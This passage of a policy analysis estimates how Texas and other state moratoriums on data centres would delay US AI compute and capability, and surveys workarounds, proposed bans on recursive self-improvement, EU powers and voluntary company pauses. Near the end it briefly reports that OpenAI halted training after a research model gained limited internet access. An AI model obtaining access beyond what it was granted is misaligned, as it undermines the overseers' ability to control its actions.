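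Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and can replace Abbott's instructions to the regulators that day. New laws will take longer, because the legislature meets from 12 January and bills it passes in the spring generally take effect on 1 September. A moratorium lasting until then would run for about seven and a half months. But since the election, Hinojosa has tried to reassure business, telling CNN "It is not that I hate data centers".

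Repealing the tax exemption has the clearest support from both parties of any measure, with 23 of the 31 state senators in favor, but it would slow building only a little. If three-quarters of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt site is taxable equipment, the state's 6.25% tax would add about $1.8 billion, or 5%, to the total cost. That is only slightly more than the interest on six months of delay.

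### How much compute a delay could remove

Most of the data centres that American developers expect to open in 2027 are already under construction, so new moratoriums will mainly affect 2028 and later. According to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Curi reports, Texas accounts for 41% of the new American capacity due in 2028, and a hold of more than six months would cause long delays there. Curi also writes, without naming a source, that nearly two-thirds of the country's 2028 capacity could face delays. That share seems to combine Texas with Ohio, Georgia and Arizona, the three states adding the most capacity after Texas, where Democrats also won. The winners in Ohio and Georgia favour restrictions but have not yet decided which ones, so two-thirds is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

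Suppose American data centres have 100 units of AI compute at the end of 2027 and are due to add 150 more, spread evenly over 2028. That would match the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. Texas would supply 41% of the new units, or about 62. If every Texas site opened six months late, about 31 of those units would arrive in 2029 instead.

| New capacity delayed | Length of delay | US compute at end of 2028 | Shortfall | Time behind schedule |
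|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 250 | 0% | 0 months |
| Texas, 41% | 6 months | 219 | 12% | 1.7 months |
| Texas, 41% | 12 months | 189 | 25% | 3.7 months |
| Two-thirds of the US | 6 months | 200 | 20% | 2.9 months |
| Two-thirds of the US | 12 months | 150 | 40% | 6.7 months |

Total compute falls behind schedule by much less than the length of the delay, because existing sites keep running and other states keep building. If the United States had three-quarters of the world's AI compute and other countries built on schedule, the worldwide shortfalls would be three-quarters as large as the American ones. By the same method, a 53-day delay to every new Texas site would reduce American compute by less than 4%. Abbott's freeze was narrower, applying only to sites that still needed permits.

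Capability would be delayed even less, because algorithms would keep improving. If effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, is growing 15-fold a year, a 12% shortfall in training compute would delay progress by about two and a half weeks, and a 40% shortfall by a little over two months. These estimates are somewhat low, because researchers also need compute to develop better algorithms.

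The leading AI companies could also protect their training runs by outbidding other users for scarce chips. OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could buy plenty more from others. Customers would then be the first to face higher prices and tighter usage limits, and a campaign against data centres would slow the adoption of AI more than it slowed improvements in capability.

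### Ways around a moratorium

Developers can move projects to another state or country, but not quickly. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a project that left Texas in early 2027 would not open before 2029. Relocation therefore does little to prevent a shortfall in 2028, but it makes a permanent one less likely. If projects moved abroad, American compute could stay lower permanently, but world compute would recover once the new sites opened. This assumes the new sites have spare power and local support, which is less certain if opposition keeps spreading.

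A developer with its own power plant doesn't have to wait for a grid connection, and can answer the complaint that data centres push up household bills. One of the first permits after the Texas freeze was for a gas plant to serve a $24 billion data centre that SpaceX proposes in the Rio Grande Valley. The 35-turbine plant would produce about 750 megawatts. But a gas plant needs an air permit, which Texas had stopped issuing, and its fumes give neighbours a new reason to object. In Memphis, residents began monitoring the air around a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI because of its turbines, and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued.

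Data centres could also use less power when demand on the grid is highest. Researchers at Duke University estimate that the existing American grid could take about 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down for about 22 hours a year. Those 76 gigawatts are about two-fifths of the 183 gigawatts that Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete by 2032. Cutting consumption at peak times would reduce the need for new power lines and plants, but it would not reduce objections to noise, water use and the loss of farmland.

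Finally, companies can get more from the sites they already have. Each year's new chips do about 40% more computing with the same electricity, so replacing five-year-old chips with new ones gives more than five times as much compute from the same power supply. Even a complete ban on new data centres would therefore slow the growth of compute without stopping it.

### Will the national buildout slow?

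Brookings argued in July that moratoriums will not slow the national momentum behind projects already under way. It considers local pauses useful only if governments use the time to gather data, make developers disclose more and negotiate benefits for residents. It also warned that broad, long-term bans could cause serious financial trouble for many firms.

Minevich, writing in Fortune after the elections, expects an AI slowdown, "at least for now". He cites analysts who think 10 to 15 gigawatts of planned capacity may not come online by 2027, and predicts a wave of regulation from the new Congress. But he believes opponents would accept data centres that pay for their own grid upgrades, publish their water and energy use, and cut consumption at peak hours.

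These forecasts differ less than they seem. Brookings is right about 2027, since a moratorium on permits rarely stops a site that is already under construction. But it wrote before the Texas election, when the only statewide pause was in New York, which has a small share of the buildout. Minevich is probably right that building will become slower and more expensive. He goes too far in calling this a slowdown in AI, because delaying even two-thirds of new American capacity would barely show on a chart of what the best models can do.

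Many politicians also want terms like those Minevich lists. Hinojosa's conditions could lead to a bargain with developers, and most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently. But an early bargain is less likely after Abbott's final permits. Analysts at the investment firm TD Cowen think the permits will strengthen demands from Hinojosa's party for a firm stand.

### Limits on AI itself

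Some politicians want to restrict AI models as well as data centers. Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act and a superintelligence bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would both prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The prohibition would directly target the research loop that seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic.

Such a ban would be hard to draft. AI already writes code for the researchers who build the next models, so a broad ban would outlaw work that every leading company does daily. A ban on fully automated research would be easier to accept, but it might take effect only after most of the acceleration had happened. Enforcement would also be difficult, because inspectors would have to know what happens inside the companies. Even METR's investigation at Anthropic did not establish precisely how much of the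 speedup came from AI.

Federal law is unlikely to go that far soon. Trump opposes slowing AI down and can veto bills until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision 99 to 1. Democrats used the House vote against Republicans in the 2026 campaign, which may make another attempt less attractive.

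States can still restrict particular uses. New York's legislature has passed a five-year moratorium on selling toys with built-in AI chatbots and a bill against AI companions that suggest to children that they are real people. Both were awaiting Governor Hochul's signature in early September. Laws like these lower the ceiling on adoption in one small market and have almost no effect on capability.

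The European Union has stronger powers over models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A 3% fine equals about eleven days' revenue, which a fast-growing company could absorb. Losing access to the European market would cost far more. Developers might change a model to avoid that, or release it everywhere except Europe. European adoption would then slow, but capability would continue to grow elsewhere.

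Separately from the backlash, AI companies have paused work voluntarily. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Short pauses like this one and Anthropic's achieve little when only one company stops. In the response to Amodei's announcement mentioned earlier, forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of the length of the pause. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped.

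### How AI compares with the technologies that opponents capped

In the earlier comparison of ten technologies, lasting caps tended to occur where a technology had a substitute at similar cost, needed permits and faced weak demand. Which of these conditions apply to AI depends on whether opponents are fighting a particular data centre or the technology as a whole.

| Feature | A data centre in one place | AI models and their use |
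|---|---|---|
| Substitute at similar cost | Yes, a site elsewhere | For some tasks only |
| Permit needed | Yes | Mostly not |
| Weak demand | No | No |
| Few large sites | Yes | For training, not for use |
| Prominent accident first | No | No |

A town that refuses a data centre gives up tax revenue and some jobs, but its residents can still use AI. This makes local bans easy to pass but limits their effect, since AI users hardly notice them. Giving up AI itself would be a much greater sacrifice, because a programmer or translator who stopped using it would work more slowly than competitors who didn't.

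The clearest difference between AI and American nuclear power or supersonic airliners is demand. AI companies' revenue was growing several-fold a year in early 2026, and the price of renting chips was rising. Demand could still weaken if revenue fell short of what was needed to pay for all the planned data centres. Local opposition would then be much more effective, because a developer who doubts a project has little reason to fight for it.

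Opposition to AI also came early. American voters turned against data centres within four years of ChatGPT's release, while the shortest lag in Bauer's three cases was eight years. Opponents have therefore organised at many sites before construction began, as they did with the American supersonic airliner. It is too late for them to do the same with AI itself, because hundreds of millions of people already use it.

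No AI accident has yet changed policy the way Fukushima did in Germany. If one did, American opponents of AI would have no single decision to fight over, because no federal law requires developers to get a licence before they train a model. Minevich expects some members of Congress to try to write the executive branch's current reviews of frontier models into law. If that law required approval before release, officials could hold back a model by not deciding, as European governments did with genetically modified crops.
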